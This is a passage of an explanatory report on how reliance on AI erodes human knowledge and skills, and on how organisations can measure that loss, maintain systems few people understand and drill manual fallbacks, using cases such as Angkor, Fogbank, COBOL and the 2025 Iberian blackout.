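Acemoglu and colleagues derive two policies. A regulator could add random error to the AI's advice. It would first suppress the advice completely until general knowledge has recovered, then allow it up to the most beneficial level of accuracy. Alternatively, a community could get better at pooling what its members learn, which in the model always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

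Blurring has several drawbacks that better sharing does not. It would be risky even if companies accepted it. When knowledge is very widely shared, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the collapse threshold. Collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is then at least 80% of the threshold. A regulator who aimed for it but overestimated the threshold by a quarter would cause the collapse the policy was meant to prevent. Blurring would also give today's patients worse advice than the AI could provide. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no developer has a reason to degrade its own product and that countries competing over AI are unlikely to agree on a limit.

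In the model, people learn, decide and leave within one period. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this omits older generations who teach. Anthropologists have argued that humans evolved to live long past childbearing partly because grandmothers helped to feed and raise the young. Senior doctors and engineers similarly pass on knowledge for reasons that AI advice doesn't remove, such as reputation and care for their apprentices. If they add even a little general knowledge each year, X can't settle at zero.

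Robbins is right about the mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues get the same result when they let AI generate some general knowledge. But their result also shows that a small, steady inflow of knowledge may prevent total collapse and still leave knowledge at a very low level. The older generation must also be replaced. The senior radiologists of 2050 are trainees today, and if they never learn to read a scan alone, few people will be able to fill the grandmother's role. Robbins's argument therefore gives a profession perhaps thirty years to respond.

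Kallel and El Louadi make a different objection, that AI now produces general knowledge in large amounts. Their main example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 strengthen the point. The objection is a serious problem for the basic model in fields where AI makes discoveries. AI helps less with knowledge that people gain only by handling cases, such as how a particular town's water network behaves in a frost.

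They also stress that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the model's conclusions depend. The best evidence that people share less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, activity there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. The drop fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it.

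### A measuring plan

An institution doesn't have to wait for these arguments to end. Before it introduces an AI system, it can set up a test of its own:

1. Test everyone without AI on old cases whose correct answers are known, and record the time they take.
2. Draw lots to decide which teams get the AI first, and keep at least one team without it for as long as that is safe and fair.
3. Repeat the test after three months, a year and two years, with new cases of the same difficulty and under supervision.
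4. Test some people on their first day without the AI and others after two weeks without it.
5. Compare trainees who use AI with trainees who don't, and report them separately from experienced staff.
6. Record how long staff work on a case before they look at the AI's advice, and count the notes, talks and case reports they produce for colleagues.

The fourth step would help answer a question the colonoscopy studies leave open. If people do badly on the first day and well after two weeks, they need a short refresher more than retraining. The last step gives early warning that staff are thinking less or sharing less. Kallel and El Louadi advise distinguishing people who contribute less from those who stop altogether, because those who stop are the main cause of collapse in the model.

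Using old cases also makes the test smaller. A hospital using live colonoscopies would need about 800 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in the share that find an adenoma. With recordings that all contain an adenoma, it could detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of adenomas found with about 300 viewings per period, or 15 doctors watching 20 recordings each. The real numbers should be somewhat higher, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. Recordings also don't test how well a doctor handles the camera, but this may matter less than it seems. According to Margondai and colleagues, research on pilots found that automation left their manual skills largely intact but eroded their ability to work out what had gone wrong and what to do next. The test should therefore include cases where something unusual happens.

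### When a lost skill matters

Some declines in skill are not worth preventing. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills, and few people regret that engineers can't use a slide rule. Before trying to preserve a skill, an institution should ask who would need it and when.

For colonoscopy, a rough calculation can weigh the gain from AI against the loss of skill. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of eight points. If the Polish loss of six points is real and both figures hold at the same hospital, the loss outweighs the gain only if doctors work without AI in more than 57% of examinations. The gain is less certain than this suggests. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more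 than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals that found higher detection with AI at every level of skill, but Zhou's own hospital saw no benefit and stopped using it. Where AI doesn't raise detection, even a small loss of skill makes it not worth using.

An average over many examinations is the wrong measure for a service that can't wait. A hospital could postpone most colonoscopies for a week during an outage with little harm, but an ambulance dispatch centre has to handle calls immediately, so its staff need unaided skill even if they use it for only three hours a year. Keeping them in practice is part of planning for operation without automation.

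People also use a skill to check the AI while it is running. A doctor who can no longer spot an adenoma alone can't tell when the system has missed one, so this skill matters every day, not only during an outage. Any skill that trainees need before they can learn a harder one also matters every day. An institution can let a skill lapse if it is needed for none of these purposes, but only after checking with the people who do the work.

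## Maintaining systems that few people understand

A skill that nobody uses day to day may still matter because an old system will one day need repair. Maintenance debt is the repair, updating and documentation that an owner has put off and must do later. It builds up easily because a canal or a payroll program can keep working for years after the last person who understood it has left.

### Angkor's canals

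Angkor, the capital of the Khmer kingdom in what is now Cambodia, covered about 1,000 square kilometres by the 13th century. Over some 600 years, its people built a network of canals, embankments, moats and reservoirs to control floods and water the fields. Builders extended what they found and reused old parts for new purposes, without an overall design, until thousands of parts depended on one another. In the 15th century, the court and most of the population moved south-east.

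*The demise of Angkor* (Penny, Zachreson and colleagues, 2018) uses the archaeological map to model the city's water network as 1,013 channels and 617 junctions, then simulates floods. At a fork, water divides according to the size of the channels. If a flood runs fast enough through one branch, it erodes and deepens that branch, which then takes a larger share of the water. The flow in the other branch slows and drops its silt, so that branch shrinks and even more water goes the other way. Canals further along the shrinking branch then run short of water. In the model, small floods do almost no lasting damage, but above a certain flood size, damage increases sharply and spreads through the network.

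Archaeologists have found that one canal eroded its bed to as much as 8 metres below the surrounding land, probably within about 80 years of 1350, and that silt filled others in the south. Tree rings show two droughts that each lasted decades, with some very wet years between them.

The cascade is an inference. Nobody can measure how easily the medieval banks eroded, so Penny and colleagues tried a wide range of values. Their model leaves out repair crews and burst banks. It also includes every mapped channel, though people had probably stopped using some of them. They suggest the network had been more resilient when it was smaller and simpler, but could not test this because later building hid the earlier layouts.

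Some repairs may have weakened the system. Past Global Changes, a network that studies past climates, describes local alterations that kept water flowing during the droughts but made the structures easier for a strong monsoon to erode.

In a statement from the University of Sydney (2018), Penny said that the weakness in the network provided "a mechanistic explanation" for Angkor's demise. Four months later, Penny, Hall and colleagues (2019) complicated that explanation in *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline*. They examined pollen, charcoal and soil from the moat of Angkor Thom, the city's walled centre. Signs of human activity there declined steadily from about 1316, and by the end of the century plants had overgrown the moat. So the canals may have failed because the elite who ran them had already left. The evidence comes from one place in the moat,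 and the researchers had to set aside three of nine radiocarbon dates, so the exact year is doubtful.

The two papers could both be right, since a flood does more harm to canals that nobody repairs. An assessor should worry most about how large and interconnected a system has become if the canals failed first, but counting the maintainers is more important if the people left first.

### How working systems lose their experts

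Fogbank is a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. It had also dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot line.

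The agency recognised the risk and sensibly planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment on the pilot line in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But the plant opened a year late, and the agency moved some of the pilot line's money to other warheads. It shelved the substitute partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, although it had warned in its own review of an earlier programme that this assumption is often wrong. Production problems in 2007 then delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year. The overrun came to $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

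The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes how staff reconstructed the manufacturing process from historical records, but the records were not enough. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, later explained that the original raw material had contained an impurity the finished product needed, and modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing all of them before they retired would not have revealed it.

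The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, objects that GAO found bad management rather than missing expertise. That fairly explains the delay, which matched the late opening of the plant almost exactly. But the agency needed a plan for relearning the process only because it had lost the knowledge. The government could also afford the loss. The $69 million was about 2% of the W76 programme's estimated cost in 2009, and the agency said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, as the Center also reported. The government had the money and eight years to recover the process, but a water company with a broken pump controller would have much less time.

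Good records help if people can find them. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of American warheads until 1989 and documented every process in detail. After the plant closed, the records went into a vault. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that people almost forgot about them, but that they still guide its work.

Many old computer programs have the opposite problem from Fogbank, because they have never stopped running. COBOL, a programming language from 1959, is still used to handle payrolls, pensions and bank accounts. In 2019 GAO identified the ten old federal systems most in need of modernisation. The systems, several of which used COBOL, were between 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run and maintain. In April 2020, when the pandemic caused a surge in unemployment claims, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who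 knew COBOL. The historian Mar Hicks has argued that people blamed COBOL unfairly, because the newer website in front of the old programs was the part that failed. If so, officials misjudged which part of their system needed help.

Owners often leave these programs alone because replacing them is expensive and risky. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent about five years and more than A$1 billion replacing its core system. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new system in April 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. A manager who has seen this can reasonably put off a replacement for another year, but by then more of the people who could help will have retired.

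### More code, fewer readers

Somebody once understood each of those COBOL programs. When AI writes the code, there may never have been such a person.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they go into the product. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried a label marking them as AI-written. Review changed just as much:

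| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. For every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review. After the increase there were 310, and about 99 had no human review, roughly nine times as many. The number with a written human comment also grew, from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore doing more work but seeing a smaller share of what the company shipped.

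The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against slow damage, because He and colleagues point out that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to change. Reversals per developer rose by about 40%, since there were more changes to reverse. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller rise could have been chance. AI may therefore have helped least where maintenance debt tends to be greatest.

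Open-source AI projects show a similar trend. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in spring 2026 than in early 2024. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with visible signs of AI, and to 46% for the rest. Part of the fall may be because changes were longer and more routine, and so needed fewer comments per line. About 80% of ordinary changes without signs of AI still had a human review, as in 2024, but the share fell below 30% for accounts that submit changes in bulk.

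In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of maintainers with 239 valid responses, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Code review used to spread knowledge as well as catch mistakes. When one person wrote a change and another checked it, at least two people understood it to some extent. When an AI writes the change and a person approves it without comment, there may be nobody who understands it. The person who asked for the change knows what it should do, but not necessarily how it does it or what else it affects.

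### Whether AI-written code is harder to maintain

The most reassuring evidence comes from an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant, and others then modified the resulting code without AI. *Echoes of AI* (2025) found no consistent difference in how easily they could modify code written with AI and code written without it.

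*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers five newer agents that write whole changes by themselves. It examined 37,623 pull requests and followed the accepted ones for 90 days. On several measures of quality and upkeep, the agents differed more from each other than from humans. A manager should therefore test the agent the team uses, because AI-written code varies too much between agents to be called good or bad as a whole.

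Other studies are less encouraging. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites earlier work that found 63% more "code smells", patterns such as very long functions that often cause trouble later, in AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced such problems through 302,600 AI-written commits and describes them as hidden maintenance costs. GitClear, a company that sells code analysis, reported in 2025 that copied lines had risen from 8.3% of changed lines in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024. Its data cannot show that AI caused the increase, but duplication makes code harder to maintain because a flaw has to be fixed everywhere it was copied.

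*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) concludes that agents' code causes problems that compound as people build on it, and that standard measures of complexity do not fully capture these problems. This could be true even though *Echoes of AI* found no harm. Suppose each change makes the next one take 1% longer. An experiment with a single follow-up change could not detect this, but after 100 changes, the next one would take 2.7 times as long as the first.

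Some developers reply that untidy code no longer matters because an AI will maintain it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested this with 33 tasks on matched pairs of cleaner and messier code. The agent was as likely to finish a task in either version, but it did less work to get there in the cleaner code.

### A growing queue of known flaws

AI has also become very good at finding faults in existing software. According to the French technology site Clubic, the public record had gained more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The record shows when flaws were found rather than when they were introduced, so the surge doesn't mean that software became twice as bad in a year. Finding old flaws helps if somebody then repairs them.

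Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, or 1,400 in every 100,000. That share has hardly changed while the number of recorded flaws has roughly doubled, so the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too.

In many places, software flaws are found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that a critical review by VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and they have had little time to act on recent reports. Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according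 to Krebs on Security. But a small project may have only one or two people who know what else a repair would affect.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. That week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

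There may still be an indirect connection. Organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. This official explanation covers only that outage and can't be assumed to apply to the others.

A patch changes a working system, and the person installing it may not know what depends on the part it changes. If each patch has a 1% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one breakage is about 10% in a month with ten patches and about 63% in a month with 100. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

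Installing a patch on a few machines first would catch many of these faults, but it leaves the other machines open to attack for longer. Attackers exploit so few flaws that an owner can patch the most dangerous ones immediately and test the other patches properly. This works only as well as the owner can predict which flaws attackers will choose, and AI could make that harder by reducing the work needed to write an attack.

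### AI that repairs old code

AI can also reduce maintenance debt by reading, documenting and updating old code. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (2025) describes how three developers completed 39 migrations, with 595 code changes, over twelve months. AI generated 74% of the changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations by hand. Amazon said in 2024 that AI had cut the time to upgrade a typical Java application from 50 developer-days to a few hours. By mid-2025 the bank Morgan Stanley had used an AI tool to turn nine million lines of old code into plain-English descriptions, and estimated that this had saved its developers 280,000 hours.

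The companies produced these figures themselves and have said little about what broke later. But the savings are too large to dismiss, and AI models have improved a great deal since. The savings don't conflict with the small gain that He and colleagues found in older code, because that figure covers all kinds of everyday work, not only planned migrations.

Software is also easier to recover than Fogbank was. Source code is a complete record of a program's instructions, so an AI has more to work with than the weapons agency had in its archives. But it often omits the reasons for them, so a strange rule in a pension program may be a mistake or may implement a court ruling from 1987.

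Updating a Java application is an easier case because the program should behave exactly as before, and existing tests can check much of that automatically. Many COBOL programs have few tests and long-outdated specifications, and small differences in how the translated program behaves can matter. By default, COBOL drops extra decimal places, while a translated program may round them. If a bank calculates interest on ten million accounts, an average difference of half a cent adds up to $50,000 each time. The safest method is to run the old and new programs side by side on the same real cases and have someone who knows the business explain every difference. AI makes the translation much cheaper, but it does less to reduce the need for that person.

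### Three tests for a maintainer

An owner can check how well the staff understand a system by asking whether anyone can explain it, rebuild it from source and change it safely without the tool that wrote it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to test the first. Independent auditors choose a recent piece of work and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. Nobody has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one person must be able to answer without AI help. If they can't, any release that depends on the work waits until they can. Auditing a random sample keeps the effort manageable. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. When Bodkin and colleagues proposed the method, nobody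 had tried it at a leading AI company, so its costs and the fairness of its grades are unknown. They designed it for AI laboratories, but a tax office could use a simpler version.

An owner can test whether a system can be rebuilt by asking someone who did not build it to produce a working copy on an empty machine from the stored source code and written instructions. The copy should give the same results as the live system on last month's cases. Common obstacles include a missing password, a code library that no longer exists and a repair that somebody made on the live system but never saved. The Fogbank agency planned such a trial on its pilot line and then cut it short. An owner should finish the trial while the live system still works, because a failure then means only lost time.

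For the third test, the owner picks a small change that the system needs, such as a new tax rate, and gives it to a maintainer who did not write the code. The maintainer works on a copy with the AI switched off, and the owner records how long the change takes and what else it breaks. Ideally, the owner then repeats the test with an AI from a different supplier. If the maintainer fails alone but succeeds with the second AI, the system can survive losing one supplier but not all of them.

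A system that fails any of the tests needs work before it gets new features. AI can draft the missing documentation in hours, but the draft may contain convincing errors. A maintainer can check it by using the draft to predict what the system will do in twenty unusual cases, then running those cases.

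## Planning and testing operation without automation

A maintainer can take a week to change a tax rate with the AI switched off, but an ambulance dispatcher has to answer the next call immediately. A service that can't wait needs a manual fallback, meaning the equipment and trained staff to run without automation. Many organisations have written plans for a fallback, but whether it works depends largely on what the staff have practised, and they get less practice as the automation improves.

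### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. But after months of watching a screen, even an experienced operator may have lost that skill.

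Besides losing manual dexterity, operators find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and those who have only been watching lack a picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that picture. Someone who has to take over from a machine within a minute must act without it. Watching more closely doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

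Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Suppose five shifts share a control room. If the automation fails once a month, each shift handles two or three failures a year. If it fails once every five years, each shift handles one every 25 years on average, and many operators will never see one. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, where that is impossible, practise on a simulator.

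Automation weakens pilots' ability to diagnose problems more than their ability to fly by hand. In a 2014 study by the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed than they did flying by hand.

Air France flight 447 combined a rare fault with a crew who had not practised for it. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure an Airbus A330's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. Correct readings returned within about a minute. By then the co-pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft went into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The crew never recognised it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected,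 and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. (One accident can't show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall, and airline travel became much safer while airlines were automating.)

### Four fallbacks in use

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert based on interviews with staff, describes how the attackers also tried to hinder repairs. They wiped computers, disabled the devices that carried commands to substations, and set backup power supplies to switch off. Crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a security training institute, reports that all customers had electricity again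 within three to six hours.

The control systems took much longer to recover, and two months later the three companies were still working under constraints. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) suggests that the distributors were attractive targets partly because their automation allowed someone to open breakers remotely. But they restored power quickly because crews could still operate the equipment without automation. SANS warns that utilities which rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually.

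Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, lost much of its computer network to ransomware on 19 March 2019 and refused to pay the ransom. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, but the division that shapes aluminium into products fell to roughly half of normal output in the first days. The attack cost the company around $70 million. Staff worked from printed orders, and some retired employees came back to help. They were useful because they had learned the job before the computers arrived, so a company can't count on this kind of help for long.

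A ransomware attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several large London hospitals, did more harm to patients. The two hospital groups affected most postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures, and services took months to recover fully. The company put the cost at about £33 million. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death. Hospitals could not match blood to patients at the usual speed, so they used more type O blood, which is safe for most people without a full match. This substitute worked, but stocks were limited, and the health service had to appeal for donors.

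The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with rising voltage on the grid, not with a failed AI system, but it is still a good test of a fallback because more than 50 million people lost power and operators had to restart two national grids. According to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, Spain began its restart by drawing power from France and Morocco, while Portugal began with two of its own "black-start" stations, which need no outside electricity.

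The ENTSO-E (2025) chronology shows how much outside help mattered. The power failed at 12:33, Spanish time. A line from France was live again by 12:44 and one from Morocco by 13:04. Portugal's two stations failed to start at first and started only at 16:11 and 17:26. At 18:36 a line from Spain began to speed up Portugal's recovery. Portugal had its whole transmission grid back at 00:22 the next day, and Spain at about 04:00. By 07:00 the Spanish grid operator had restored 99.95% of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

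Black starts also failed in several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and operators had to restore power there from neighbouring areas. Failed telephone links at distributors and power stations further slowed restoration. ENTSO-E's expert panel therefore recommended realistic black-start tests and joint exercises at least every three years, and voice links that work for 24 hours without public networks. A network code drafted by the European Commission (2016) already covered simulations and tests of restoration, so requiring tests doesn't guarantee that the equipment will start in a real blackout.

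Esade's *Are we prepared for the next blackout in Spain?* reports that Spanish employers first put the cost of the 2025 Iberian blackout at €1.6 billion, and the economy minister later put it at €800 million at most. Esade links at least five deaths to the blackout, some caused by home ventilators that stopped or by generator fumes. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* cites eight reported deaths across Spain and Portugal.

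| Case | Service kept at first | Time to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | None for 225,000 customers | 3–6 hours for power, over two months for full control | No total in the American accounts |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | About half in the worst-hit large division | Weeks | About $70 million |
| London laboratories, 2024 | Mainly urgent tests | Months | About £33 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | None from the mainland grid | 12–16 hours in the worst-hit areas | €0.8–1.6 billion in Spain |

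The Ukrainian fallback was the fastest, partly because the job was small and physical. A crew could see whether a breaker was closed, and each breaker they closed restored some customers. A laboratory's work is harder to do by hand because each result has to reach the right doctor with the right patient's name on it. The Iberian restart needed distant teams to act in the right order, so a broken telephone link could hold up people who knew what to do.

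### Preparing a drill

An organisation can prepare and test its own fallback in six steps:

1. Rank its functions by the harm that each hour without them would cause.
2. Set a minimum service for each function.
3. List the people, paper, spare parts and permissions that the minimum requires.
4. Switch the system off and provide the service without it.
5. Measure how much work the staff complete, how fast and how accurately.
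6. Fix what went wrong and repeat the drill.

An organisation that has mapped its dependencies already knows how long each function can stop. It should rank the functions separately for outages of an hour, a day and a week, because losing a payroll system for an hour does almost no harm, but losing it for the last week of the month could leave thousands of people unable to pay their rent.

The list in the third step should include whatever staff need before they can begin, such as a door code, a printed telephone directory or a way to sign in. Permissions are easy to forget, but somebody on every shift needs the authority to switch the AI off, and staff need to know which decisions they may then make without asking a manager. CISA advises planners to assume that an attacked control system is actively working against safe operation. For an AI system, this means practising a case in which it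 keeps running but gives wrong instructions, because staff then have to notice the problem before they can use their fallback.

To keep drills safe, staff can first work by hand on copies of real cases, then take over the live service for an hour with the automation ready to resume. Later drills can come without warning and at night, when fewer experienced people are at work, but a surprise test on a live emergency line should not come first.

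How often to repeat the drill depends partly on staff turnover. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, about half of those present after three years will have missed the last drill. An interval of three years may suit the large joint exercises that ENTSO-E's panel proposed, but the people who would do the work need practice far more often. Bainbridge's short period of hands-on control in each shift also avoids having to find a free day.

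### A laboratory loses its automation for five days

Consider a laboratory that receives 1,000 tests a day and can do 400 by hand. In a five-day outage it leaves 600 undone each day, or 3,000 in total. After the repair it can process 1,100 a day, but 1,000 new tests keep arriving, so it reduces the backlog by only 100 a day and needs 30 days to clear it. In general, the number of days needed is

T = d(n − m)/(c − n)

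Here d is the length of the outage in days, n is the number of new tests per day, m is the manual capacity and c is the capacity after repair.

If staff have lost practice and can do only 200 tests by hand, the backlog is 4,000 and takes 40 days to clear. That looks like a moderate deterioration, since the recovery is only a third longer. But now assume that 300 of each day's tests are urgent:

| Manual capacity per day | Tests undone after five days | Days to clear the backlog | Urgent tests delayed |
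|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3,000 | 30 | 0 |
| 300 | 3,500 | 35 | 0 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 40 | 500 |

If the laboratory can process 400 tests a day manually, it can do all 300 urgent tests and 100 routine ones. If it can process only 200, it delays 100 urgent tests a day, or 500 over the five-day outage. The harm rises sharply once manual capacity falls below the minimum service, but the length of the backlog doesn't show that rise.

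If overtime after the repair raised output from 1,100 to 1,200 a day, the laboratory would clear even the larger backlog in 20 days, but this would not help the 500 patients who needed an urgent result during the outage. Blood samples also spoil, so the laboratory may be unable to clear some of the backlog until patients come back to give new ones.

A two-hour drill would reveal the loss of practice. If the laboratory works 16 hours a day, a manual capacity of 400 tests a day means 25 an hour, so the staff should finish 50 during the drill. If they finish only 25, the daily capacity is nearer 200. Even that may be too high, because people can work at a pace for two hours that they can't sustain for five days. About 125 tests arrive during the drill, so 100 would be left undone, which the laboratory can clear the next day with its normal spare capacity. The laboratory should keep a machine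 ready for urgent samples that fall behind, and run the 25 finished tests through it afterwards to check for mistakes.

### Why firms let standby skill lapse

Finding such a serious weakness was worth delaying a hundred tests, but maintaining a skill takes more effort than discovering that it has been lost. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models maintaining skill as an investment. In the model, the AI outperforms the worker when it functions, but it sometimes fails. A firm chooses how much work to give the worker, which lowers output now but can preserve or build skill for later.

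Practising without AI can lower a firm's total output if the AI rarely fails. In a simple example with invented numbers, an AI handles 100 cases a day and a practised worker handles 60. If the worker does the job unaided one day in ten, the firm loses an average of 4 cases per day that the AI is available. Without practice, the worker would handle only 20, so practice adds 40 cases on each day the AI is down. If the AI is down 10% of the time, practice gains an average of 4 cases a day and loses 3.6, a slight net gain. If the AI is down 1% of the time, practice gains 0.4 and loses about 4.

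At that level of reliability, practice at working without automation is worthwhile only if handling a case during an outage is worth about ten times as much as handling an ordinary one. In a hospital it may well be. But much of the harm from an outage falls on patients, so a hospital that counts only its own losses will stop practicing too early.

Workers' ability to change jobs also affects how much practice a firm offers. Since the 1960s, economists following Gary Becker have argued that competitive firms won't pay for general training, because trained workers can take their skills to another employer. Singh and colleagues prove the narrower result that mobility reduces investment in training when workers respond only weakly to differences in how much a job will teach them. When workers respond strongly, and standard pay scales prevent firms from competing on wages, a firm may offer more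 practice to attract them.

Firms may not give that practice to the people an outage planner would choose. A firm that cares only about its fallback gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to gain, but a firm competing for staff has a reason to favour more skilled workers, who value the extra skill most. A hospital could then have excellent day staff and a night shift that can't work without AI. In the model, one firm can also train people while another hires from the same pool. In an outage that hits both, the firms would compete for the same few people.

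In this model, a more capable AI can increase practice rather than reduce it when workers are mobile, because they have more to learn from a stronger system. Greater reliability can increase or reduce practice, which may be highest when the AI mostly works but occasionally fails. The model is theoretical, and Singh and colleagues do not test it on real firms. It covers only workers who perform worse than the AI.

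Singh and colleagues mention several ways employers can keep skills in use: periods without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access to it, and rules that make people record a judgement before they see the AI's. A customer or regulator can give employers more reason to practise by asking for the results of the last drill instead of a copy of the plan. For example, if a hospital's contract with a laboratory requires 300 urgent tests a day during an outage, the laboratory has a reason to pay for the practice.

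### When nobody could take over

Practice can't help with a task that is too fast for people. On 28 April 2025, Spain's grid had shunt reactors that could have lowered its voltage, but operators switched them by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) states that about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32 and that operators could not connect the rest in time. Voltage began to climb at many points at about 12:32:00, and the last link to France failed at 12:33:24. The panel recommended switching the reactors automatically. The grid therefore needed more automation to prevent a collapse, though recovering from one still required people who could work without normal systems.

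Bainbridge set out a rule for responding to failures in automated systems. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop automatically. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

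A high volume of work can make a human fallback impossible, just as high speed can. If a bank's AI checks 100 card payments a second for fraud, and a person needs one minute for each, replacing the AI would take 6,000 people working at the same time. The bank could instead keep a simple program as a backup that approves small payments and asks for an extra code for large ones. This would miss more fraud and annoy more honest customers, but the bank can measure both in advance by running the program on last month's payments. Simple software also has few parts that can fail, and a new employee can understand it in an afternoon.

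Some tasks are too difficult for simple rules, such as finding faint tumours in thousands of scans each night. If the main AI fails, a second AI may be the only way to keep the service going, provided it passes the earlier checks for shared parts, shared errors and reserved capacity. The owner should also send it perhaps 5% of the real work every day to confirm that it still functions and that staff can use its output. A smaller model on the owner's own machines doesn't depend on another supplier's spare capacity, but it may do the job less well.

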